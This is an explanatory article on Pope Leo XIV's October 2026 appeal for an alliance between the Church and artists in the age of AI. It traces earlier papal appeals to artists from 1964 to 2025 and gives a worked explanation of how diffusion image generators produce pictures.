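# Pope Leo XIV's October 2026 appeal for an alliance between the Catholic Church and artists in the age of AI

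## What happened on 2 October 2026, and the background to it

On the morning of Friday 2 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV received a group of artists and exhibition curators in the Consistory Hall of the Vatican's Apostolic Palace. They were taking part in "The Art of Possibility: Weaving Together", a meeting organised by the Dicastery for Culture and Education, a Vatican department. In *To the Artists participating in the Meeting* (Leo XIV, 2026), he told them that the Church needs them, especially now that people have to tell human art apart from what machines produce. He asked for a renewed alliance between the Church, artists and cultural institutions, aimed at "safeguarding what is human". He set out no programme or conditions for it.

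The Holy See Press Office published the full text the same day in *Audience with artists and curators of the Meeting "The Art of Possibility"* (2026), and a shorter version of the central passage appeared on @Pontifex, the pope's X account. In *Pope Leo says AI lacks the "spark of humanity"*, Scribner (2026) quoted the shorter version for the news site Axios, under a headline about an alliance "against AI", words Leo did not use in the address.

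### Leo XIV, his name and his hosts

The cardinals elected Robert Francis Prevost on 8 May 2025, making him the first pope from the United States, according to *Pope Leo XIV*, a profile by the US bishops' conference (USCCB). He grew up in Chicago, took a degree in mathematics in 1977 and joined the Augustinian order the same year. He spent much of his working life in Peru, first as a missionary and teacher of priests and later as bishop of Chiclayo, before Pope Francis called him to Rome in 2023 to run the department that deals with bishops. *Biography of His Holiness Leo XIV* (2025), in the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano, gives these details and adds that Francis made him a member of the Dicastery for Culture and Education in October 2023. He therefore already had a tie to the dicastery whose guests he addressed in October 2026, though perhaps not a close one, because Francis named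 him to six other dicasteries on the same day.

Leo XIV chose his name partly because of AI. Two days after his election, he told the cardinals that he had several reasons, but that the main one was Leo XIII, who wrote *Rerum Novarum* in response to the first industrial revolution (Holy See Press Office, *Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, 2025). That 1891 text dealt with the conditions of the working classes and, according to Crux (2025), laid out the framework for the Church's modern social doctrine. Leo XIV thinks that another industrial revolution is under way, and he named AI as a new challenge to "human dignity, justice and labour". Catholic News Service's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* reports an interview that July in which he said he feared a shortage of decent jobs, and that this had been in the back of his mind when he picked the name. He added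 that the Church is "not against the advances of technology, not at all".

The Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) records that he signed his first encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. *Magnifica Humanitas* is about the human person in the time of AI. The name Leo therefore points first of all to work and wages, but the October address mentions the lives of people who work in culture only in a sentence near the end. Most of the address concerns what art is and what the Church hopes to learn from it.

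A dicastery is a department of the Vatican's central administration, roughly equivalent to a ministry. The Dicastery for Culture and Education has two sections. The education section supervises Catholic schools and universities. The culture section, according to the Holy See's *Dicastery for Culture and Education*, handles relations with "the world of culture", helps bishops look after their archives, museums and church art, and starts conversations with people who profess no religion. That last task partly explains why a Vatican office commissions contemporary art, including the Holy See's pavilion at the Venice Biennale, a large international exhibition. Leo began his address by thanking his guests for their help with the pavilion.

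### How much a speech, a post and an encyclical count

Catholics do not owe the same assent to everything a pope says, and Leo's remarks on art and AI draw on texts of different rank. Infallible teaching is not at issue here, since a pope teaches infallibly only when he explicitly defines a doctrine of faith or morals for the whole Church. In a 2024 guide for the Jesuit magazine America, James T. Keane counts two cases, in 1854 and 1950.

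An encyclical does not carry that kind of infallibility, but it ranks high among a pope's ordinary texts. It is a letter to the world's bishops, in practice meant for everybody, and since 1891 popes have used encyclicals to set out Church teaching on social questions. Adibuah, in *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?*, attributes "significant doctrinal weight" to them. Speeches rank near the bottom. Keane puts papal audiences and homilies in his lowest group, together with interviews and remarks on aeroplanes. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN also ranks addresses below encyclicals, exhortations and decrees. The two rankings differ in places. For example, EWTN puts the *motu proprio*, a decree that a pope issues on his own initiative, first, while Keane puts it well below encyclicals. Keane concedes that the Vatican has no strict rules.

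Both rankings rest on a passage in the Second Vatican Council's *Lumen Gentium* (1964), in which the bishops asked Catholics for a "religious submission of mind and will" to the pope's authentic teaching, even where he does not teach infallibly. Catholics are to judge how far he means to commit them by the character of the document, how often he repeats the doctrine and his manner of speaking. The October address is a type of document that carries little weight. Repetition could give it more, and there is a precedent. Adibuah points out that John Paul II's talks at his weekly audiences between 1979 and 1984 became the basis of a body of thought on sexuality, the "theology of the body".

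Some parts of the speech also have more backing than others. When Leo told the artists that algorithms lack "the spark of the human", he quoted the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on the spark that authentic art preserves. He cited nothing for the "ontological difference" between art and machine output. The council was writing about faith and morals, so a Catholic engineer who thought the pope had described image generators badly would presumably not be dissenting from Church teaching.

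If the Vatican still handles papal tweets as it planned to in 2012, the 2 October post on X carries at most the weight of the speech it shortens. In December 2012, shortly before Benedict XVI opened the account, Archbishop Claudio Celli, then the Vatican's head of social communications, said in the BBC's *Will the Pope's tweets be infallible?*, "There will be no dogmatic aspect to Papal tweets." His colleague Paul Tighe explained that staff would prepare a "Twitter version" of each important speech and that the pope would approve every one. Smithsonian's *The Pope's Tweets Are Official Church Doctrine*, from the same period, calls the tweets "part of the church's magisterium", its teaching authority, but names no official who had said so. Its headline overstates the case, though the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a pope can teach with authority without defining dogma.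 The post does bring the speech more readers. When Leo took over the @Pontifex accounts in May 2025, they had 52 million followers across nine languages, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presence of the Holy Father on social media* (2025).

### How an image generator makes a picture

Leo told the artists that a machine generates images "through statistical calculation based on millions of images created by others". How accurate this description is depends on the machine. The account below covers diffusion models, a common kind; *Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (2025) lists Stable Diffusion, Imagen and FLUX among them.

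Training begins with existing pictures, which a computer stores as numbers. The training program takes one and adds random noise, like the static on an old television, at a strength anywhere from faint to overwhelming. A neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers, then predicts the noise from the noisy picture. Because the program added the noise, it can compare the prediction with the actual noise and adjust the network slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times with other pictures and noise strengths. Once the network can predict the noise, subtracting that prediction from the noisy picture cleans it.

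A single pixel is enough to show the arithmetic. Let −1 stand for black and 1 for white, and suppose that a pixel in a training photograph has the value 0.5, a light grey. The mixing rule, which *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) sets out, is

noisy value = *a* × clean value + *b* × noise, with *a*² + *b*² = 1,

where *a* gets smaller as the noise gets stronger. Take *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6, and let the random draw for the noise be −1. The pixel becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, a darkish grey. Now suppose the network predicts that the noise was −0.9. Running the rule backwards gives (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9) ÷ 0.8 = 0.425 as the estimate of the clean value. The truth was 0.5, so this is close, and the remaining error of 0.1 in the noise is what further training tries to reduce.

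No network could do this from one pixel alone, because a value of −0.2 might be a dark pixel with little noise or a light one with a lot. But the network gets the whole picture at once, and in training it has learned how pixels tend to go together statistically. For example, a spot with blue sky on every side is probably blue sky.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network predicts the noise, the program removes some of it, and the two steps repeat until an image emerges. The written request steers this removal. A separate text model, often CLIP, turns the words into a list of numbers, which the denoising network takes in along with the noisy picture. During training, the developers leave the words out some of the time, so the same network learns to predict noise both with and without a request. During generation, the program makes both predictions at each step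 and then exaggerates the difference between them. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this method, which is called classifier-free guidance.

Suppose the request is "a snowy field", and partway through, at the same noise level as before, one pixel stands at −0.2. Without the words the network predicts noise of −0.5, which implies a clean value of 0.125, a middling grey. With the words it predicts −0.8, which implies 0.35. A guidance strength of 2 means going twice as far from the first prediction towards the second: −0.5 + 2 × (−0.3) = −1.1, and the implied clean value rises to 0.575. The word "snowy" has made the pixel brighter. The program does not jump straight to 0.575. It moves part of the way, lowers the noise level and runs the network again on the result. (The numbers here are invented, and many systems do all this on a compressed version of the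 picture, a "latent space", and unpack it into pixels at the end. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) describes that variant.)

"Statistical calculation" is a fair phrase. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) describes the purpose of a diffusion model as learning to draw samples from a data distribution, which means producing new pictures of the kind its training set would lead one to expect. That is statistics in the textbook sense. Leo is also right that the process depends on pictures other people made. Every step is arithmetic, and the program can brighten the snow in a picture without any experience of cold.

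"Based on" is the weaker part, because it can suggest a collage. A trained network has only the numbers that training adjusted and does not search its training pictures while it runs. Those numbers can still fit some pictures so closely that the network reproduces them almost whole. Chance also affects the result, because the same request gives a different image when the starting noise is different.

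The larger omission in Leo's sentence is the person who wrote "a snowy field". Leo treats the machine as the only maker on its side of the comparison. That person may have taken the first result, or may have spent a month rejecting results, rewording the request and painting over the output. Leo's description fits the first case much better than the second.

### What "ontological difference" means

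Ontology is the branch of philosophy concerned with what things are. An ontological difference is a difference in what two things are, as opposed to how they look or how good they are. For example, a perfect counterfeit banknote matches a real one so well in paper, ink and printing that no bank could tell them apart. But only one is money, because the central bank issued it and a forger made the other.

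An aesthetic difference, by contrast, is one people can perceive. Leo told the artists that the ontological difference comes "even before" the aesthetic one. This implies that a machine's picture would differ in kind from a work of art even if it were just as beautiful or looked exactly the same. An experiment in which viewers fail to tell the two apart therefore cannot refute him, and he cannot use clumsy AI pictures as evidence for his view.

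This protects the claim from one sort of evidence, but Leo still has to show that origin determines what counts as art. Everyone agrees that a banknote is genuine because the central bank issued it. Many differences in origin don't change what a thing is, though. Ice from a freezer and ice from a pond are both ice. Anyone who thinks art is like money in this respect has to name what in its origin makes it art, and Leo proposes the human spark.

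That fits how Catholic writers use the word. In December 2025 the magazine Inside the Vatican (2025) described the concern in Leo's earlier remarks about AI as "ontological", meaning that he worried about "the very nature and reality of man" and not only about who would control the technology. If he had the same concern in October, his claim about pictures depends on a claim about the people who make them.

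## Papal appeals to artists from Paul VI to Francis, 1964 to 2025

Paul VI told artists in the Sistine Chapel in May 1964 that the Church needed them. Leo XIV quoted the passage in October 2026 and called it a landmark. Between the two speeches, the Second Vatican Council appealed to artists in 1965, John Paul II in 1999, Benedict XVI in 2009, and Francis in 2023 and 2025. The earlier appeals bear on what Leo meant by "renewing" an alliance, because his predecessors did not agree on whether it was old, new or damaged, and two of them did not use the word "alliance".

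### Paul VI in the Sistine Chapel, 7 May 1964

Paul VI had been pope for less than a year when he celebrated a Mass for artists on Ascension Day. Monsignor Francia organised these Masses, which Pius XII had been the first pope to encourage. Paul VI (1964), in *«Messa degli Artisti» nella Cappella Sistina*, began by trying to calm his guests' nerves. He wondered aloud whether artists had ever come to the pope before. They had dealt with popes for centuries, he said, but in other ways, and at some point the two sides had lost touch. He told them that he was their friend, and not only because popes have always liked to surround themselves with splendid things.

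Then he told the artists why he had sought them out: "We need you." His ministry was to preach, to make the invisible world of God accessible and even moving, and artists were the masters of that work. Leo's quotation ends there. Paul VI went on to say that teachers of logic or mathematics also make difficult things accessible, but artists can do so while keeping the sense of mystery. He used the German word *Einfühlung*, often translated as "empathy", for the ability to grasp through feeling what thought cannot. Without artists, he said, the Church's ministry would become "stammering and uncertain", and priests would have to turn into artists themselves.

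Paul VI describes the Church as strongly dependent on artists, but only to communicate a message it already has.

He also complained that the friendship had soured, as happens among relatives, though he thought it had never broken. "You have abandoned us a little," he told his guests. He said they had gone to drink at other fountains, but granted that wanting to express other things was legitimate. He was hurt by art that offended the Church as guardian of all humanity, of the complete definition of the human being and of human health and stability. He also accused artists of forgetting that their job is to express something. People don't know what you are saying, he told them, and often you don't either, and the result is a language of Babel. He did not always find the intuition, ease and happiness he thought art should have. He named no artist or movement. The remark about Babel might refer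 to abstract painting, and the one about the human being to distorted figures, but this is a guess.

Paul VI was at least as hard on the Church. He said it had made artists suffer by imposing imitation as the first rule on people whose gift is to create. It had told them they must follow its style, its tradition, and certain masters and canons. "We have sometimes put a cloak of lead on you," he said. "Forgive us!" The Church had then abandoned artists in turn. It had not explained its mysteries to them or made them its pupils and friends, so the religious art they produced was docile and stunted. Worse, it had resorted to substitutes such as the oleograph, a colour print made to look like an oil painting. He pleaded lack of money but admitted that this cheap art had served both beauty and the worship of God badly.

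A month after Leo's speech, the art platform e-flux published Giuliano's *Does the Church Need Artists?*, a critical reading of this homily. Giuliano credits Paul VI for the apology but argues that the pope was inviting artists to renew the language of faith, not necessarily to "challenge the conception of the human" that they had to represent. The wording of the homily supports this. Paul VI apologised for imposing styles but made no similar apology about subjects. He promised artists a "free and powerful" song within the purposes that tie art to worship, and he expected them to come to the Church for the theme and even the inspiration. In his defence, he was speaking at a Mass, largely about art for churches, and whoever commissions an altarpiece usually chooses the subject. But his complaint about art that offends against the human being applied to much more than art for churches.

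After this confession, Paul VI proposed peace, saying, "We must become allies again." As proof that the Church meant it, he cited the Constitution on the Sacred Liturgy, the first text issued by the council of the world's bishops then under way in Rome. It contained a page on religious art, which he described as "a great act of the new alliance with the artist". He said the Church had signed the pact and was waiting for artists to sign it too. He put off discussing practical measures, except to say that artists who took part in Masses like this one needed religious instruction and a proper workshop, and that neither would be enough without sincerity.

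### The council's message and the Vatican's modern art collection

The next appeal had a far larger audience. At least 100,000 people in the square heard Paul VI's homily when the council closed on 8 December 1965, and millions more followed it on television, according to *Four-Year Council Closed By Pope* (1965), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The message to artists was one of a set of closing messages, collected in Salt + Light Media's *Pope Paul VI's Closing Messages of Vatican II* (2018).

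In *Address of Pope Paul VI to Artists* (1965), Paul VI spoke in the name of the council to poets, musicians, architects and people in theatre and cinema, as well as painters and sculptors. He repeated that the Church needed them and added a reason unrelated to preaching. The world needs beauty "in order not to sink into despair", he said, and artists create it. He called them "the guardians of beauty in the world", a title that Benedict XVI and Francis both later used.

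The message left out the apology and repeated the complaint more mildly, as a hope that artists would free themselves from passing tastes and from "the search after strange or unbecoming expressions". The Church also made its friendship conditional, declaring itself the friend of those who are friends of "genuine art". Paul VI asked artists not to refuse to put their talents "at the service of divine truth". A message of three paragraphs is perhaps a poor place for a confession, so the omission shouldn't be given too much weight. But none of the later appeals repeats the apology either, although two of them cite the 1964 homily directly.

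Paul VI took a more concrete step to address the breach he had complained of when he inaugurated a collection of modern art in the Vatican Museums on 23 June 1973, a date given in the Museums' *Pope Francis meets artists in the Sistine Chapel* (2023). The collection includes works by Vincent van Gogh, Marc Chagall, Henri Matisse and Francis Bacon, according to Artdaily's *Pope hosts artists in Sistine Chapel, even some who attracted controversy*. It also has newer pieces by photographers such as Rinko Kawauchi and Mimmo Jodice, and by the new-media collective Studio Azzurro.

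Bacon is the surprising name on that list. He was an atheist who painted screaming popes, and his work is far from the ease and happiness that Paul VI had asked for. The Vatican's taste, or at least its curators' taste, seems to have widened after 1964. But it is safer to hang a picture like that in a museum than over an altar. The 1964 pact was about art for worship, so a museum collection can't show that artists ever accepted it.

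### John Paul II's letter of 1999

John Paul II appealed to artists by letter, this time without a gathering. His *Letter of His Holiness Pope John Paul II to Artists* (1999) addressed everyone "passionately dedicated" to the search for new "epiphanies" of beauty. He had written poems and plays, and he drew on that experience in the letter. Cardinal Paul Poupard, then head of the Pontifical Council for Culture, a forerunner of today's dicastery, mentioned these personal reflections when he presented the letter to the press on 23 April 1999 (Vatican Information Service, *John Paul II*, 1999).

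In his 1999 Letter to Artists, John Paul II described the estrangement more gently than Paul VI had, and he did not blame the Church for it. He wrote that in the modern era a humanism "marked by the absence of God" had developed alongside Christian humanism. This had sometimes separated art from faith, at least in the sense that many artists had lost interest in religious themes. Yet his opening section describes the dialogue between the Church and artists as unbroken for two thousand years, which is hard to reconcile with the separation he reports nine sections later, and harder still with Paul VI's homily.

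John Paul II said, in nearly the same words as Paul VI, that the Church needs art to make the world of the spirit perceptible, but he was more practical. He said the Church needs musicians because believers' melodies have nourished the faith of many others, and architects because people need somewhere to meet. He praised the architects who built churches after the destruction of the Second World War. He also asked whether art needs the Church, and answered roughly that art would be much poorer without it. He argued that religion poses the most vital personal questions, and that the Christian belief that God became a man gives artists an especially rich subject.

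He asked artists, especially Christian artists, to rediscover this religious depth. His appeal included artists of "the most recent technologies in the field of communication", whom he listed alongside writers, actors and musicians without commenting on the difference.

John Paul II also explained what an artist does more fully than the other popes did. He wrote that only God creates in the strict sense, because only God brings something out of nothing. A human craftsman "uses something that already exists, to which he gives form and meaning". The craftsman resembles God in doing this, and God hands on to the artist "a spark of his own surpassing wisdom". John Paul II added that artists express themselves in what they make, so other people can come to know their inner life through their works.

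If human artists also start from what already exists, Leo can't distinguish a machine's output from art just because the machine relies on other people's pictures. The difference would have to be that an artist gives the work meaning or has an inner life to disclose. Leo's "spark" also has an obvious forerunner in John Paul II's divine spark, though Leo cited his own encyclical for it and spoke of a spark of the human.

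John Paul II (2000) followed up the letter within a year, when artists came to Rome in February 2000 for their own celebration in the Jubilee, the Catholic holy year. He told them it was time to "return to that fruitful alliance between the Church and artists". He added that this presupposed that Christian artists lived their faith deeply.

### Benedict XVI's meeting of November 2009

Benedict XVI's officials marked the letter's tenth anniversary with another meeting, which they presented as a way to repair the Church's relationship with the arts. Archbishop Gianfranco Ravasi, by then head of the culture council, announced it in September 2009, and Vatican Radio reported it under the headline *Pope Seeks to Restore Alliance between Art and Faith* (2009). Catholic Online's *Meeting Called Between the Pope and Artists* quotes the organisers' reason, that "the alliance between the Christian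 faith and the arts has been broken". No pope had made so strong a claim, and Paul VI had insisted that the friendship was disturbed but never broken.

The organisers had room for up to five hundred artists in the Sistine Chapel. About 250 came on 21 November, both Catholics and non-Catholics, according to Catholic News Agency (2009). Benedict told them that some were perhaps "remote from the practice of religion", and he invited them all to "friendship, dialogue and cooperation". He quoted Paul VI at length, including the line about a faltering ministry. He left out the remark about the leaden cloak but recalled that Paul VI had wanted an objective look at what had disturbed the relationship between the Church and artists. The full speech is in the Holy See Press Office's *Incontro del Santo Padre Benedetto XVI con gli Artisti nella Cappella Sistina* (2009).

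Benedict saw the trouble mostly in the world outside the Church. He spoke of weakening hope, distrust between people and growing signs of "resignation, aggression and despair". He said genuine beauty could help by giving people a healthy "shock", an idea he credited to Plato, and pulling them out of their resignation. He approvingly quoted the painter Georges Braque, "Art is meant to disturb, science reassures." This was quite a change from 1964, when Paul VI asked artists for ease and happiness. Benedict asked his guests to be "heralds and witnesses of hope" and not to be afraid of the source of beauty, meaning God. In return, he assured them, "Faith takes nothing away from your genius or your art."

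The press instead picked out Benedict's criticism of contemporary beauty. *Pope Benedict Meets Artists from Around the World in the Sistine Chapel* (2009), a Reuters story carried by All Art News, reports in its first sentence that he called such beauty often "illusory and deceitful". He did use those words, but about "the beauty that is thrust upon us". The Italian verb he used was *propagandare*, to publicise or push, which suggests advertising at least as much as galleries. Reuters was still close to his meaning, because he also said that this false beauty takes the form of "indecency, transgression or gratuitous provocation", a common complaint about contemporary art.

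Benedict addressed artists in universal terms in 2009. The Catholic News Agency column *Beauty, the Bearer of Hope* observes that one might have expected him, as an authority on the liturgy, to call for a new generation of art for churches. Paul VI's pact had been about worship, and although the council's 1965 message had already moved toward broader themes with its remark about despair, by 2009 worship had nearly dropped out of the appeal. The most visible project to follow, the Holy See's first pavilion at the Venice Biennale in 2013, was also outside the churches.

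### Francis's two appeals, 2023 and 2025

Francis received around two hundred artists in the Sistine Chapel on 23 June 2023, fifty years to the day after Paul VI opened the modern art collection. The guests included the film director Ken Loach, the sculptor Anish Kapoor, the musician Caetano Veloso and the architects Jean Nouvel and Bjarke Ingels, according to Wallpaper's *Pope Francis to the world’s creatives* (2023). USCCB's *Artists, like prophets, must share truth for a better world, pope says* (2023) reports that the cellist Issei Watanabe played an instrument made from the wood of migrant boats recovered near Lampedusa.

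Francis called the Church's friendship with artists both "natural" and "special" in the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with artists participating in the meeting organized for the 50th anniversary* (2023), and did not mention any estrangement. He worried that specialists, busy with immediate needs, lose sight of how rich and contradictory life is, and said that artists take that richness seriously. He told them, "In your creations, you always put something of yourself," and compared them to children, who bring something new into the world, and to prophets, who say uncomfortable things.

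Francis wanted artists to be a critical conscience for society, to expose its "false myths and new idols", and to help people distinguish genuine religion from trite religion. This gave them much more freedom than Paul VI had, who expected artists to take their themes from the Church. Francis still had a test for true beauty, which was harmony, meaning a unity that preserves the differences between its parts. He contrasted it with uniformity and with a globalisation that "standardizes everything", a worry that Leo would repeat. Towards the end of his address, he asked artists not to forget the poor, who also need art and usually have no voice.

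One guest, Andres Serrano, caused an argument. His 1987 photograph *Piss Christ* shows a plastic crucifix submerged in urine. The Catholic agency ACI Africa called the photograph blasphemous in its headline, *Pope Francis Addresses Artists, Including Creator of Blasphemous Crucifix Photo* (2023), but only "controversial" in the article. Francis acknowledged that some artists confront people to make them think, and The Independent's *Pope Francis invites artists to the Sistine Chapel* gave Serrano as the example. Serrano told reporters that he was surprised by the invitation and "even more surprised that [Francis] gave me a thumbs-up", Artdaily reported. He took it to mean that the Church understood he was a Christian artist and not a blasphemous one.

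Francis's thumbs-up was not a judgement on the photograph, and he did not mention Serrano or the picture in his speech. Critics of the invitation could also have quoted Paul VI, who warned artists off "unbecoming expressions" in 1965, and Benedict, who warned them about "gratuitous provocation". But the Vatican does seem to have changed its mind about whom it wanted to talk to. Bishop Paul Tighe said that it was "ready for a conversation" and wanted to take account of how artists see the world. In the Diocese of Gary's *Artists, like prophets, must share truth for a better world, pope says* (2023), he adds that it hoped to take part in events "on the more secular end of things", such as literary festivals.

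Francis next appealed to artists in February 2025, when about 10,000 of them came to Rome from almost a hundred countries for another Jubilee, according to Periódico Avenida (2025). Francis had bronchitis, and the Vatican cancelled his Saturday audience and a meeting with actors at the Cinecittà film studios. The Mass in St Peter's went ahead on 16 February. Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, the head of the Dicastery for Culture and Education, celebrated it and read out the homily by Francis, who died two months later.

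Francis (2025), in *Jubilee of Artists and the World of Culture*, built his appeal around that day's Gospel reading, the Beatitudes, in which Jesus calls the poor, the hungry and the weeping blessed. He wrote that the world's crisis was above all "a crisis of meaning" and that artists have the task of helping humanity not to lose its way. He called them guardians of beauty, as Paul VI had, and guardians of the Beatitudes, who listen to the poor, prisoners and refugees. He anticipated the objection that a wounded world has more urgent needs than art, and answered that art is "not a luxury" but something the spirit needs.

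Francis also asked artists and others in culture to help people tell the songs of sirens from "authentic appeals to humanity", borrowing the images of a leaden echo and a golden echo from the poet Gerard Manley Hopkins. Leo's demand in October 2026 that people distinguish human art from machine output is similar, but Francis was asking artists to judge messages, not to identify who or what had produced them.

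### Where the word "alliance" occurs

A count of the word "alliance" shows that its use was unsettled before Leo. The table includes John Paul II's 2000 speech because its phrasing is closest to Leo's.

| Appeal | Where the word occurs | What the pope meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Paul VI, homily, 1964 | "allies" once, "new alliance" once | A lapsed friendship to resume, and a new pact on religious art |
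| Paul VI, council message, 1965 | Twice | An old and fruitful bond that artists should not let break |
| John Paul II, letter, 1999 | Heading of section 6; sections 10 and 14 | "New" in section 10, but in section 14 it has "always existed" |
| John Paul II, speech, 2000 | Once | A past bond to which it is time to return |
| Benedict XVI, address, 2009 | Nowhere | He spoke of friendship |
| Francis, audience, 2023 | "Allies" once | Artists share causes that are dear to him |
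| Francis, homily, 2025 | Nowhere | He spoke of a mission and a calling |

In 2009 the word "alliance" came from people other than Benedict XVI. Ravasi's council used it before the meeting, and afterwards L'Osservatore Romano commented, in a piece on the Holy See's website, that Benedict had again proposed "l'alleanza di un tempo", the alliance of former times. So "alliance" had become the Vatican's usual term for describing these meetings, whatever the pope himself said.

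*Alleanza* is also the ordinary Italian word for the covenant between God and his people in the Bible, and *nuova alleanza* is the Christian New Covenant. Paul VI was preaching at a Mass, so he was almost certainly aware of this meaning. The English word "alliance" lacks it and sounds more like a coalition, which tends to have an enemy. That may be part of why a headline writer so readily wrote "against AI".

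Leo did not say which alliance he wanted to renew. The Italian text, *Artisti partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dal Dicastero per la Cultura e l'Educazione* (2026), has *un'alleanza*, "an alliance", and the official English also uses the indefinite article. If he meant the long partnership that produced the Sistine Chapel, "renew" is the right verb, and he was using it much as John Paul II did in 2000. The word fits the 1964 pact badly, because that pact was about art for worship, which Leo did not ask for.

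Leo's purpose is also new. Paul VI and John Paul II wanted an alliance that would help the Church communicate the Gospel. Leo wants one "for safeguarding what is human", and he includes cultural institutions, which the earlier popes had not named as partners. The nearest precedent is Francis, who in 2023 called artists his allies in defending human life, social justice and the poor. Leo's appeal contrasts more sharply with that of Paul VI, who in 1964 described the Church as the guardian of humanity and some artists as people who had offended against it, whereas Leo asked artists to help guard humanity.

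### False art before image generators

All six appeals rest on the belief that artists can reach people in ways the Church's own preaching often can't. The popes also distinguished true art or beauty from false, but their criticisms of the false kind changed. Paul VI criticized obscurity in 1964 and fashion in 1965. John Paul II warned against working for "empty glory", popularity or profit. Benedict attacked beauty that stirs up the will to dominate others, and Francis attacked "cosmetic" beauty that hides the truth and serves an unjust economy.

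In each case someone was at fault, either an artist who had been vain or obscure or a business that had been greedy, and the popes could appeal to them to do better. None of the six appeals had to address a picture that might be beautiful, harmonious and inoffensive but still lack an author in John Paul II's sense.

Paul VI came closest to addressing machine-made images when he criticized the oleograph, a cheap, mechanically produced picture that imitated painting. He did not discuss what kind of thing an oleograph was. He objected that the Church had treated artists badly by buying substitutes for their work, and he counted this among the Church's own sins. His criticism would apply more to a bishop who decorates a church with AI-generated images today than to an engineer. John Paul II's list of addressees and the inclusion of Studio Azzurro in the Vatican's collection suggest that the popes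 did not regard technology in art as suspect in general.

The first four appeals didn't mention image generators because no capable ones existed yet. Francis didn't mention them either when he spoke in the Sistine Chapel in June 2023, although companies had released several to the public in 2022 and many of his guests had probably tried one. He told the artists to reject "artificial" beauty, but he was talking about make-up. He knew about AI, and spoke about it at the G7 summit a year later.

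## What Leo XIV said about art and AI before October 2026

Francis left the subject of machine-made pictures to his successor, Leo XIV, who came to it gradually. In November 2025 Leo contrasted art with algorithms that repeat whatever is popular. In January 2026 he complained about what AI was doing to creative work, and in May he wrote about a spark that art preserves. The October address echoes all three, but goes further than any of them by claiming that a machine's picture is a different kind of thing from a work of art.

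### The cinema address of November 2025

On 15 November 2025, Leo received more than 160 film professionals in the Vatican's Clementine Hall, according to AsiaNews' *Pope to directors and actors* (2025). Sunday Examiner's *Pope asks cinema luminaries to continue to challenge, inspire and give hope* (2025) reported that the front row included the directors Spike Lee and Gus Van Sant and the actors Cate Blanchett and Viggo Mortensen.

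In *Encounter with the World of Cinema*, Leo XIV (2025) told his audience that the logic of algorithms "tends to repeat what 'works'", whereas "art opens up what is possible". He said that not everything has to be "immediate or predictable", and asked them to defend slowness, silence and difference where these served the film. The Dicastery for Culture and Education may have had this passage in mind when it named the October 2026 meeting "The Art of Possibility".

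The address doesn't mention AI. Just before the remark about algorithms, Leo lamented that cinemas were disappearing from cities and neighbourhoods, and a little earlier he spoke of digital screens that are always on. He was therefore probably thinking of the programs that streaming services and social networks use to choose what people see, not programs that generate pictures.

Programs of that sort do tend to repeat what works. A streaming service records which films people finish, uses those records to estimate which film each viewer is most likely to finish next, and puts it at the top of the screen. Suppose the service shows two new films to a hundred people each, and 40 finish the first and 38 the second. The difference could easily be luck, but if the program always promotes the leader, everybody is shown the first film and the second may never catch up. Engineers often make the program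 try less tested titles some of the time to address this, so "tends to" is about right. Film studios were also copying each other's hits long before they had algorithms, and the habit comes from commerce at least as much as from computers.

Cinema is also hard to contrast with machines, because it has always depended on the camera. Leo quoted the silent-film director D. W. Griffith, who missed "the beauty of the moving wind in the trees" in modern films. The camera records the wind mechanically, but the director has to notice it, point the camera at it and keep the shot. Leo used the line to introduce a verse from John's Gospel in which the wind "blows where it chooses", and he asked his guests to make cinema "an art of the Spirit".

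He also treated a film as the work of many people rather than one genius. Near the end he thanked seventeen kinds of film worker, from runners and electricians to editors and special effects technicians, and said that their work can exist only "as a whole". An AI artist could cite this passage because it allows for both machinery and works that no single person controls.

The Worden Report (2025), a personal blog, found it odd that Leo discussed film's social uses but left out what film can do in a distinctively religious sense. This overstates the omission, because Leo cited the Gospel and hoped that films would offer a glimpse of "the mystery of God", but the blog is right about the emphasis. Leo asked directors to face violence, poverty, exile, loneliness, addiction and forgotten wars, and did not ask for religious subjects. He also said that art "must not shy away from the mystery of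 frailty", a theme he took up again in the encyclical. The design blog swissmiss reprinted only the passage about algorithms and beauty, under the title *Pope Leo XIV and the Algorithm* (2025).

Leo also quoted the Second Vatican Council's 1965 offer of friendship to artists and said he wished "to renew this friendship". Eleven months later he spoke of renewing an "alliance", a word he had already used for something else.

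### "Powered by AI": the message of January 2026

Popes write a message each year for World Communications Day, the Church's day for the media. Leo XIV (2026) devoted his, *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, to AI. He dated it 24 January, the feast of Francis de Sales, the patron saint of journalists. He called faces and voices sacred because God gave them to people and each one belongs to a particular person. He considered the challenge "not technological, but anthropological" because AI systems simulate faces and voices, along with wisdom, friendship and responsibility.

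In the message, Leo wrote that AI had increasingly taken control of the production of texts, music and videos, and that much of the creative industry was at risk of being dismantled and replaced with the label "Powered by AI". He feared that this would turn people into passive consumers of "unthought thoughts" and anonymous products "without ownership or love". He also complained that companies were reducing masterpieces of music, art and literature to "mere training grounds for machines".

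When Leo wrote of "reducing" masterpieces, he seems to have been objecting to the attitude that a great work matters only as data, since training a model on a Rembrandt doesn't damage the painting, keep anyone from looking at it or infringe any copyright. Living illustrators have a more practical grievance, because companies have trained models on their pictures without asking or paying them, and those models now compete with them for work. Leo's sentence about masterpieces doesn't obviously cover them. He came closer to their case later in the message, when he wrote that the "authorship and sovereign ownership" of journalists and other content creators needs protection, but he didn't say whether that would require consent, payment or both.

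Leo made one specific demand, that media companies clearly mark content "generated or manipulated by AI" and distinguish it from content people have created. His October appeal to tell human art apart from machine output would be hard to act on without some such label. But the wording allows only two categories, and "manipulated" could put a photographer who used AI to remove a lamp post in the same category as someone who typed one line and took the first result.

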